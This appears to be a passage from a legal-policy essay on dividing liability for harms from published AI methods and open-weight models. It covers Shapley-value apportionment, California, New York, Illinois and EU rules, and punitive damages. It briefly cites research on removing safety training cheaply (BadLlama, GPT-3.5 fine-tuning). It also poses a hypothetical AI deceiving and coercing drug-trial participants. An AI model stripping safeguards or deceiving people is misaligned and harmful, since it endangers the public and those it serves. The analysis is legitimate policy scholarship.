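The framework also helps explain who gains from each part of a release. A publication most helps people who are capable enough to use it but couldn't have discovered its contents themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A new insight is most useful to strong researchers who were close to finding it, code to weaker researchers, and weights to people who can't afford the training run. R1 fits this pattern fairly well. The Berkeley researchers could use the recipe because they knew how to train models, while far more people could run the weights.

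Their most contentious recommendation is about the excuse that another group would soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should count the chance that attackers would discover the method independently, but not the chance that other researchers would publish it. The researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", because researchers can influence one another's norms, whereas attackers won't follow them. This conflicts directly with the but-for test, under which the other group's paper is a good defence. But the recommendation is for someone deciding whether to publish, and doesn't cover how a court should divide the harm afterwards.

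### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and preferred to judge each person by what they caused and what they willed.

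The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. According to Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), she listed four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being held responsible for it.

Individual responsibility is harder to trace for a published method than for a government department's decision, because officials work for the same employer and leave minutes and memos, while most of the people who built on the transformer never met its inventors. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) replied to Thompson that people conclude too quickly that no individual is responsible, mainly because their method for assigning responsibility is faulty. They and several other researchers have since tried to quantify each person's part.

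### Four necessary parties

Suppose an author publishes a method, a releaser uses it to train a model and posts the weights, a modifier strips out the safeguards, and an attacker uses the result to do $100 million of damage. If the damage would not have happened if any one of them had not acted, the but-for test makes each of them a cause of the whole loss. Charging each of them for the whole loss would collect $400 million.

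In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for dividing up what a group achieves together, and others have since used it to divide up blame. The parties join one at a time, and each is charged with the damage its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is its average charge over every possible order of arrival. Four parties can arrive in 24 orders. In this chain no damage occurs until all four have joined, so the last to arrive is charged with all of it. Each party comes last in six of the 24 orders, so each party's share is 25 per cent, or $25 million.

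In symbols, party *i*'s share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of parties, *S* stands for each group that leaves out *i* in turn, |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v(S)* is the damage that would occur if only the members of *S* had acted. For the author, the only group that matters is the other three together, and its weight is 3! × 0! / 4!, or one quarter.

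Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the formula to divide a group's blame among its members because it is the only one that has a certain set of desirable properties. For example, the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, and a member who never makes a difference gets nothing.

The equal split depends heavily on who counts as a party. If Company A both published the paper and released the weights, the chain has three parties and Company A's share is a third. If a separate subsidiary published the paper, the two companies' combined share would be half. A longer chain also reduces everyone's share. If three hobbyists, rather than one, each made a necessary change, there would be six parties, and the author's share would fall to about 17 per cent although the author had done nothing different.

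Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the formula to injury law and include only people accused of acting wrongfully. The formula divides harm among wrongdoers but can't identify them. The restriction excludes the attacker's parents, and it would also exclude the transformer's inventors unless a court found that publishing the paper had been careless.

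### A second author

Suppose a second author independently published the same idea, and either paper would have been enough for the releaser. Under the but-for test, neither author is a cause, because removing one paper leaves the other. The remaining three are still causes of everything.

Ferey and Dehez discuss a similar case in which three firms poison a salmon pond. The fish die once the pond contains 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each, so the fish die only if the large polluter and at least one of the small ones contribute. Under the but-for test, only the large polluter is a cause. Lawyers have long disliked such results. In the classic example, two separate fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The Third Restatement treats both fires as causes. Many scholars use the NESS test, which counts an act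 as a cause if it was a "necessary element of a sufficient set". Each author meets this test, because one paper together with the releaser, modifier and attacker is sufficient for the harm, and without the paper that set is no longer sufficient.

The Shapley value gives each contributor a share, which the NESS test doesn't, and it now counts 120 possible orders of arrival. An author's arrival makes the damage possible only if the releaser, modifier and attacker have already arrived and the other author hasn't. Those three can arrive in six orders, so each author gets 6/120, or 5 per cent. The two authors together have 10 per cent, and the other three have 30 per cent each.

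*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, instead defines an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins 6–5, the outcome already depends on each supporter's vote, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch first, so N is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In the two-author case, the harm depends on one author's paper once the other paper is taken away. That is one change, so each author's degree is 1/2, while the releaser, modifier and attacker each have a degree of 1.

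| | Each author | Releaser | Modifier | Attacker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author, but-for test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 400% |
| One author, Shapley | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Two authors, but-for test | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% |
| Two authors, Shapley | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Two authors, Chockler–Halpern | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An author's 5 per cent and one half measure different things. The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so a party's share depends on how hard that party was to replace compared with everyone else. Chockler and Halpern measure how close each act came to being decisive, and their numbers need not add up to a fixed total. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the exact value of such a measure may mean little, though it can rank causes by relevance.

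One could still force the second set of numbers into shares by dividing each by their sum, 4. Each author would get 12.5 per cent and each of the others 25 per cent. The idea would account for a quarter of the harm, as it did with a single author, and the two authors would split that quarter. Under the Shapley value, the idea's share falls from 25 per cent to 10 per cent with a second author and to 5 per cent with a third.

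The practical difference is whether a crowded field reduces the total share assigned to publishing. Under the Shapley value it does, so a laboratory with a dangerous method could cut its share from 25 per cent to 5 per cent by waiting until a rival was about to publish too. The releaser's share would then rise by a fifth, even if it had never read the rival's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about the whole field supports keeping the total the same. If researchers may not excuse themselves by pointing to one another, it makes sense to treat them as one party and then divide that party's share, which again gives each author 12.5 per cent.

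### Which paper people used

The calculation assumed that both papers contributed in the same way. Chockler and Halpern distinguish two cases in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same moment, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's degree is 0 because his rock never touched the bottle, and Suzy's is either 1 or 1/2, depending on which imagined changes the analyst allows.

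So if the releaser had worked entirely from the first author's paper, their measure would assign the second author nothing. The Shapley value, calculated from the same *v(S)*, would still assign that author 5 per cent, because it depends on what would have happened, regardless of whose work was actually used. Moonshot's position in early 2025 was rather like Billy's. Its recipe appeared alongside DeepSeek's, but the Berkeley and Hugging Face projects set out to reproduce DeepSeek's. It would be unfair to hold Moonshot responsible for those projects' models merely because its paper would have worked as well.

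For that reason, the Chockler–Halpern approach seems better suited to published methods when there are records of what each developer read. Often there won't be any, and a developer may have read both papers, or may have read neither and picked up the idea at a conference.

### When everyone expects someone else to publish

Friedenberg and Halpern begin with 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. An earlier formula of Halpern's bases a person's blame on how much they thought their own choice changed the odds of the harm, and reduces it if the better choice would have required a sacrifice. Under this formula, each fisherman has almost no blame, although the group is plainly to blame.

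Their remedy is to work out the group's blame first, based on how much the members could have reduced the danger by coordinating and how hard it would have been for them to coordinate. The group of fishermen has little blame if no two of them spoke the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on limits. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among the individuals.

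Laboratories that all expect a dangerous method to come out soon are in much the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten laboratories believes the harm is 95 per cent likely if it keeps quiet and 96 per cent likely if it publishes. Each has an individual blame of about 0.01. Suppose also that all ten, but no smaller group, could have lowered the probability to 20 per cent by agreeing to wait. The group's blame is then 0.76, or 0.57 after a one-quarter reduction for the difficulty of agreeing. Each laboratory's share is 0.057, nearly six times its individual blame.

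A court would have to guess at the burden of coordinating, much as it would at the expected harm of a release. The flu researchers coordinated within weeks of the board's advice, but they were a small group who mostly knew one another and needed the same few funders. AI companies compete for customers, and competition law may make some agreements between them risky.

### What the shares leave out

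In the four-party chain, the attacker and the author each get 25 per cent, although the attacker meant to wreck a water system and the author wrote a paper. The Shapley value and the Chockler–Halpern measure both ignore intent, and Chockler and Halpern left it out deliberately. In publishing law, by contrast, intent became the main difference between a murder manual and a newspaper report.

Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, degree of blame, to account for what people knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman who had the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because before firing each had a one-in-ten chance of being the cause. The calculation can also use what a person should have known, as negligence law does. The transformer's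 inventors could therefore have a high degree of responsibility for a cyberattack in 2026 but almost no blame. Company A, which trained its model to find security holes, would have far more blame.

Knowledge is still different from purpose, yet an attacker who is sure his attack will work could have the same degree of blame as a safety researcher who is sure somebody will misuse her paper. People do seem to think partly in these terms, though. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. The participants were judging performance in a counting game, so the result is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a criminal.

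The usual way to account for fault is to weight the parties. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a weighted version of the formula matches the Third Restatement's procedure, which divides damages by causation first and then by responsibility. But when all four parties are necessary for the harm, the weighted formula returns the weights themselves, so the parties can only dispute how the weights were chosen. If a judge gives the author 1 point, the releaser 3, the modifier 6 and the attacker 90, their shares are 1, 3, 6 and 90 per cent.

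Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides an AI system's history into layers, from setting its training goal to using the finished product. He would grade the people at each layer by how specific their intent was and what they could foresee. Criminal law already has a scale for this, running from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Hilbert acknowledges that the law has a gap in how to divide responsibility when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third deploys it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose mapping the same kind of chain as a graph to apportion fault among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users.

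Neither scheme has an obvious place for someone who publishes a method. Hilbert's first layer belongs to whoever chose the goal of the particular system, and a researcher who publishes a general training method chooses no goal for anyone else's model. The researcher's intent is about as unspecific as Hilbert's scale allows, which suggests a share close to zero for a paper like DeepSeek's. A paper that taught readers how to remove safeguards, and recommended it for attacks, would rank much higher.

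Even when shares are agreed, they may not determine who pays. Under joint and several liability, which many American states still apply in some form, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the people responsible. That person must then recover the others' shares. Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing the award at that stage. If the attacker has vanished and the hobbyist has no money, a releaser with a 30 per cent share could pay the full $100 million and recover at most the $10 million owed by the two authors.

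## Statutes that say who answers for a modified model

A legislature can decide in advance who is responsible for a modified model, instead of leaving a court to choose among these ways of dividing the harm after a disaster. Several have tried since 2024, and most draw the line by how many operations, or individual calculations, the modifier used in training.

To apply these statutes, suppose Company A trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $200 million and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose also that the hobbyist spent $200 removing the model's refusals and that sixty people died in the attack.

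### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The hobbyist would have had to spend 50,000 times as much to replace Company A as the developer.

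Below that line, the original developer had duties concerning every "covered model derivative". The definition included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Under its literal wording, though, a copy fine-tuned below the computing threshold counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded the hobbyist's $200 version. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since they listed the removal of safeguards among the modifications a developer had to plan for. They also instructed courts to read the bill liberally.

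Even on the literal reading, the bill would probably still have applied to Company A. It defined "critical harm" as certain disasters "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or its derivative. These included mass casualties from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The hobbyist's copy got its hacking skill from Company A's model, so the original had arguably enabled the attack. The bill did not define "materially enabled", but the phrase seems to require a real contribution, not proof that the attack would otherwise have failed. If so, pointing to the other models on the attacker's laptop would have helped Company A little.

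The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A textbook or a small open model counted as such a source, but a rival's covered model did not. This baseline was less favourable to developers than the one OpenAI used when it compared gpt-oss with the latest open models. The exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have helped Company A if the model had done the hacking itself.

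A developer could not release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban applied whether or not the developer controlled the derivative. But the duties to be able to shut models down and to report incidents covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, so Company A would not have had to recall copies it couldn't reach. For open weights, these rules therefore applied almost entirely to the decision to release.

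The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions and the resulting harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it, as far as reasonably possible. Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments suggest this would be hard when investigators have only text. The bill voided any licence clause that shifted a developer's liability under it to the people who used its model.

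California's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's training cost for a first violation ($20 million for Company A) and 30 per cent for later ones. Damages, including punitive damages, would also have been available. A violation that created an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty even if nobody was hurt, whereas an ordinary negligence claim requires actual harm.

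### New York's discarded test for other people's crimes

Of these texts, only New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, had an express rule for the attacker. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as the developer's only if three conditions were met: the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

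The families could probably meet the first condition, because the attacker used a barely altered copy of Company A's model. The second is harder to meet. Somebody was nearly certain to strip out the refusals, but a mass killing is not a probable consequence of most releases, even if it is foreseeable. "Probable" therefore sets a stricter test than section 449 of the Second Restatement, which looks at the hazards that made the defendant careless. On the third condition, the families would argue that keeping the model behind an interface was a security measure. Company A could reply that the clause concerned how to protect a release and did not forbid the release itself.

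The first version also covered models made by distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. But its duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small firm that distilled Company A's model would have had no duties. If a company sold all the intellectual property in a model and kept no rights in it, responsibility passed to the buyer. Under that rule, Novartis could have passed on responsibility for its drug label when it sold Brethine. An open-weight licence lets others use a model but doesn't transfer ownership, so the rule would not have applied.

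Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the distillation clause, the audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also dropped the test for intervening actors.

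### The laws that passed

New York modeled its amendments on SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

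All three laws treat an open-weight release as a deployment. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". None of the laws forbids a dangerous release. Company A would have to publish a report on the model, with summaries of its risk assessments, and a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. California's framework must explain how the company secures its *unreleased* weights, but nothing the framework is required to cover deals with copies other people already have.

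The hobbyist is not a "frontier developer" under California law. That term covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations to do it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an existing model. Cooley therefore advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to them.

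In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, an opponent of the bill went further, saying that smaller companies adapting open models "typically fall into that definition". This looks wrong for California and New York, where the modifier's own use of computing matters. The Illinois wording protects modifiers less, at least in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and a regulator might try to count the original developer's operations toward that threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the three states "materially identical". Most duties also apply only to companies with $500 million in annual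 revenue, so even on the broad reading the hobbyist would have to do little more than file a short report and give notice of serious incidents.

"Catastrophic risk" covers harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The sixty deaths would therefore count if the attacker left an agent to run unsupervised, but probably not if he guided the model step by step. SB 1047 would have covered both cases. Assistance with biological or nuclear weapons counts with or without human supervision.

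Like SB 1047, these laws exclude risks from information available elsewhere, but only if it is available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't exclude a risk because another company's open model, however small, provides the same information. This is close to a fixed baseline for marginal risk. The rule has little effect, though, because the laws mostly require companies to describe their risks, not limit them.

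The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley. New York penalizes failures such as not publishing a document, not reporting an incident or breaking the company's own framework, but causing a disaster is not itself a violation.

The laws leave most of the families' case to ordinary tort law. The amended New York text (New York State Assembly, 2026) creates no private right to sue but preserves existing remedies. It also lets a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* reports that Illinois doesn't create a private right to sue either.

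The required paperwork would still help the families. Illinois requires annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 under the earlier version of the bill. A jury could compare an audit or a risk summary with what the company did. The California and New York legislatures also declared that public safety depends partly on frontier developers taking "due care", and a judge could cite those declarations to support a duty to strangers.

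California legislators revised an age-check bill to exempt people who distribute operating systems under licences that let anyone copy and modify them. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) gives this as an example of matching duties to "actual knowledge and control". By that principle, Company A would answer for what it knew before the upload, and the hobbyist for what he changed. The frontier laws, however, give the hobbyist no duties, and Company A's duties barely extend past the upload.

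### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. Its heaviest duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reducing them, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and Company A's model is well above it.

According to the Act's preamble, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the preamble doesn't specify how much change that takes. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model by using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Company A's model, a third is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the modifier can't find out how much computing power the developer used, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third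 of 10²⁵ operations.

SB 1047's threshold was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas the European threshold rises with the size of the original model. A company that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to retrain Company A's model, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer under the Californian bill but not under the European guidelines. Even a modifier who crosses the European threshold is responsible only for the modification. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be covered.

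Providers of open models are exempt from supplying technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so posting the weights would not reduce Company A's duties. Under the guidelines, models whose licences restrict who may use them or for what also do not qualify. Llama would probably not qualify, because Meta's licence forbids some uses and requires the largest companies to ask for permission.

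If a developer's licence clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a system that it sells there, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. SB 1047 would not have let a developer shift responsibility so easily. Provider status affects only who answers to regulators, because the AI Act does not give victims a right to damages. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

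### Europe's rule for free software

Victims in Europe have a better chance under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or mere source code, so the directive does not cover an author who publishes only a paper, much as American product liability did not cover the publisher of the mushroom guide.

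The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". The hobbyist fits that description if he shared his copy as a hobby, and a university or non-profit laboratory usually would too. Company A's position is less clear. Posting software in an open repository is not commercial in itself, but supplying it for a price is commercial, and so, with narrow exceptions, is supplying it in exchange for personal data. Courts will have to decide whether giving away weights to attract customers to paid services is commercial. They may also have to decide whether weights under a restrictive licence count as open-source software.

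A manufacturer that builds free software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteer who wrote it is not. If a security firm sold a tool containing the hobbyist's copy and the tool injured someone, the victim could sue the firm, and the firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the flaw came from someone else's file. Similarly, in *Brocklesby*, the chart company was liable for the government's faulty procedure. The rule also gives commercial users of open models a reason to test what they download.

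The water-system attack involves no such firm, so the families' claim would be against Company A, if its release was commercial. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, as a manufacturer. Company A would say that the hobbyist had made a new product. The families would say that the model was defective from the start because anyone could remove its refusals for $200. The attacker's crime would not reduce Company A's liability, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the harm. But the families would still have to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which is difficult when the model did what its user asked.

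### Washington's competing proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. A company that deploys somebody else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The test for modification therefore depends on the importance of the change rather than the computing used. Removing a hacking model's refusals may well count as a substantial change even if it costs $200. But holding the hobbyist liable wouldn't necessarily clear Company A, which could still be sued over its own design.

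Grande (2026) reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that on 30 September 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse. The senators argued that this would push companies to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Holding makers criminally liable for misuse would be a large step, because in the Mexican gun case the Supreme Court required an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, and Company A did not want that. Congress could set a lower standard, but it would have to do so clearly.

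The White House has pushed in the other direction and, Cooley notes, wants Congress to override state AI laws. Its March 2026 legislative recommendations included a rule that states should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. That rule would cover the attacker's conduct almost exactly, though it isn't clear that damages awarded to the families would count as a penalty.

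A bill introduced in Illinois in February would set more detailed conditions for protection from liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements. Massachusetts chose a similar limit for drug labels, but *Rafferty* gave patients a claim that most states deny them, while the Illinois bill would take away a negligence claim that victims may already have. If Company A's tests had shown that the refusals could be removed in an afternoon and that the modified model could attack a water system, the families could argue that the release was reckless.

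### Licences for exports

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology but don't assign liability for the harm it causes. The US government has used them mainly on closed models. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department abandoned it that May.

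On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

American export rules generally don't apply to technology and software that are freely available to the public. If that principle covers weights, the hobbyist and the attacker could both have downloaded Company A's model from anywhere without a licence. The company could still need a licence to sell a foreign customer access through an interface, although the interface gives it far more control. The department could try to treat the upload itself as an export, but it would probably face the argument the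 professors made in the encryption cases. Khawam thinks controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points.

### One case under each text

| Text | Does the hobbyist become the responsible developer? | What Company A faces | What the families can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No, the fine-tuning was far too cheap | A ban on unreasonably risky releases, with penalties and damages | Ordinary tort law, while the attorney general sues separately |
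| New York's first text (replaced) | No | A similar ban, if the attack passed the three-part test | Ordinary tort law |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Almost certainly not | Published assessments and incident reports | Ordinary tort law |
| EU AI Act | No, he used far less than a third of the original computing | Testing and risk reduction, even for open weights | Nothing under the Act |
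| EU Product Liability Directive | Not if he shared his copy outside commerce | Liability if the release was commercial and the model defective | Compensation without proof of carelessness |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Possibly, if the change was substantial | Liability for a defective design or poor warnings | A federal claim |

In all of these texts, responsibility begins with a trained model or a finished product. None of them holds a training method's author responsible for models that others train with it. None of the versions now in force treats a distilled model as a copy of its teacher.

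### Whether computing tracks danger

The computing thresholds all exclude hobbyists, yet there is strong evidence that cheap modifications can add danger by removing a model's safeguards. Gade and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did much the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own interface, using ten examples and about 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

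Adding new skills to a model can also be cheap. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, including fine-tuning and giving it tools. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's extra training at about $294,000, or about 5 per cent of the roughly $6 million it gave for the base model. If a separate company had done that work on DeepSeek's published weights, it would have produced one of the world's best open reasoning models without coming near the European one-third threshold.

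Results vary with the skill being trained, however. Wallace and colleagues put much more effort into making gpt-oss better at hacking than a hobbyist would, with little success.

A threshold can therefore assign responsibility reasonably for one modifier and poorly for another. The hobbyist used almost no computing because Company A's model already had the skill, so it is fair to leave Company A responsible for that skill, although the hobbyist should answer for removing the refusals. But if somebody used 5 per cent of the original computing to teach a harmless general model to attack water systems, the same thresholds would leave only the original developer with duties.

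Thresholds for the original model have a similar weakness. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one. If Company A had used that much computing to train its hacking model, no American law described here would have applied to the release, however good the model was at breaking into networks. The American threshold will also cover more developers as training runs grow. Only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

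Legislators chose computing power as the measure partly because a company can estimate it, but not a model's danger, before training starts. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. The agency must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

A test of the modified model would measure the danger more directly. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring some downstream developers to test their versions for new dangerous abilities, though they warn that a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to test it well. Legislators could keep a computing threshold to decide who has to run tests, and compare the modified model with the original to decide who is responsible for what the tests find. The testing requirement would still not cover the hobbyist, because nobody would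 make someone with a $200 budget run an evaluation. Company A could itself test a copy with the safeguards removed before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

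## Rival liability rules for open-weight release

Current laws leave the families' claim for damages mostly to the courts, so the liability rule that judges or future legislators choose still matters. Some proposals would make Company A pay no matter how careful it was, some only if it was careless, and some hardly ever.

Three versions of the water-system case show how the rules differ. In the first, before releasing its weights, Company A trains away the model's refusals to see what the model can do without them, compares the result with rival models, and gives water-system operators access several months before anyone else. In the second, it posts the weights without testing the model. In the third, it never posts them, but an employee copies and sells them. In all three, an attacker gets a working copy and sixty people die.

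### Charging for the disaster in advance

Weil thinks negligence law is too lenient on careful developers, because judges seldom question the choice to do something dangerous. A developer that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability if someone bypassed the model's safeguards and used it for an enormous scam, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil would make developing the most advanced models subject to strict liability, as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger already are.

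The best argument for strict liability is that developers know more about their models than any judge or regulator, and nobody can yet list the precautions that would make a powerful model safe. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to look for new precautions, and to delay release if it finds none. Under negligence, it mainly has a reason to take the precautions other developers take. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability is easier to apply, because courts needn't decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

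That would cover the sixty deaths, but Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to pay for. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

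Weil set out the calculation in an interview with Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A jury would multiply the probability of each uninsurable disaster by its size, using the risk that the developer should have seen when it released the model. It would then spread the total over the cases in which somebody can sue and collect. A case would carry more of the total if the precautions that would have prevented it would also have made the disaster less likely. If there is only one kind of payable case, and the same precautions work equally well against both, the principle reduces to

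P = U / q

Here *U* is the expected uninsurable harm, *q* is the pre-release probability that a payable case would arise, and *P* is the punitive award in that case.

In the earlier invented calculation, Company A's release added a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so *U* is $1 billion. If a payable case had a 10 per cent chance of arising, *P* is $10 billion, because a 10 per cent chance of paying $10 billion costs the company $1 billion on average. The attack on the water system would be such a case. Compensation for sixty deaths would come to about $600 million at $10 million a life, the figure Filan gives for American regulators, though Weil notes that tort awards tend to be a little lower. With *P* added, Company A would owe about $10.6 billion.

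Weil's worked example leaves out the division by *q*. An AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total. That total is right only if the developer was certain to face such a suit. If the chance was 10 per cent, the developer's expected payment was only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

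### Where the calculation strains

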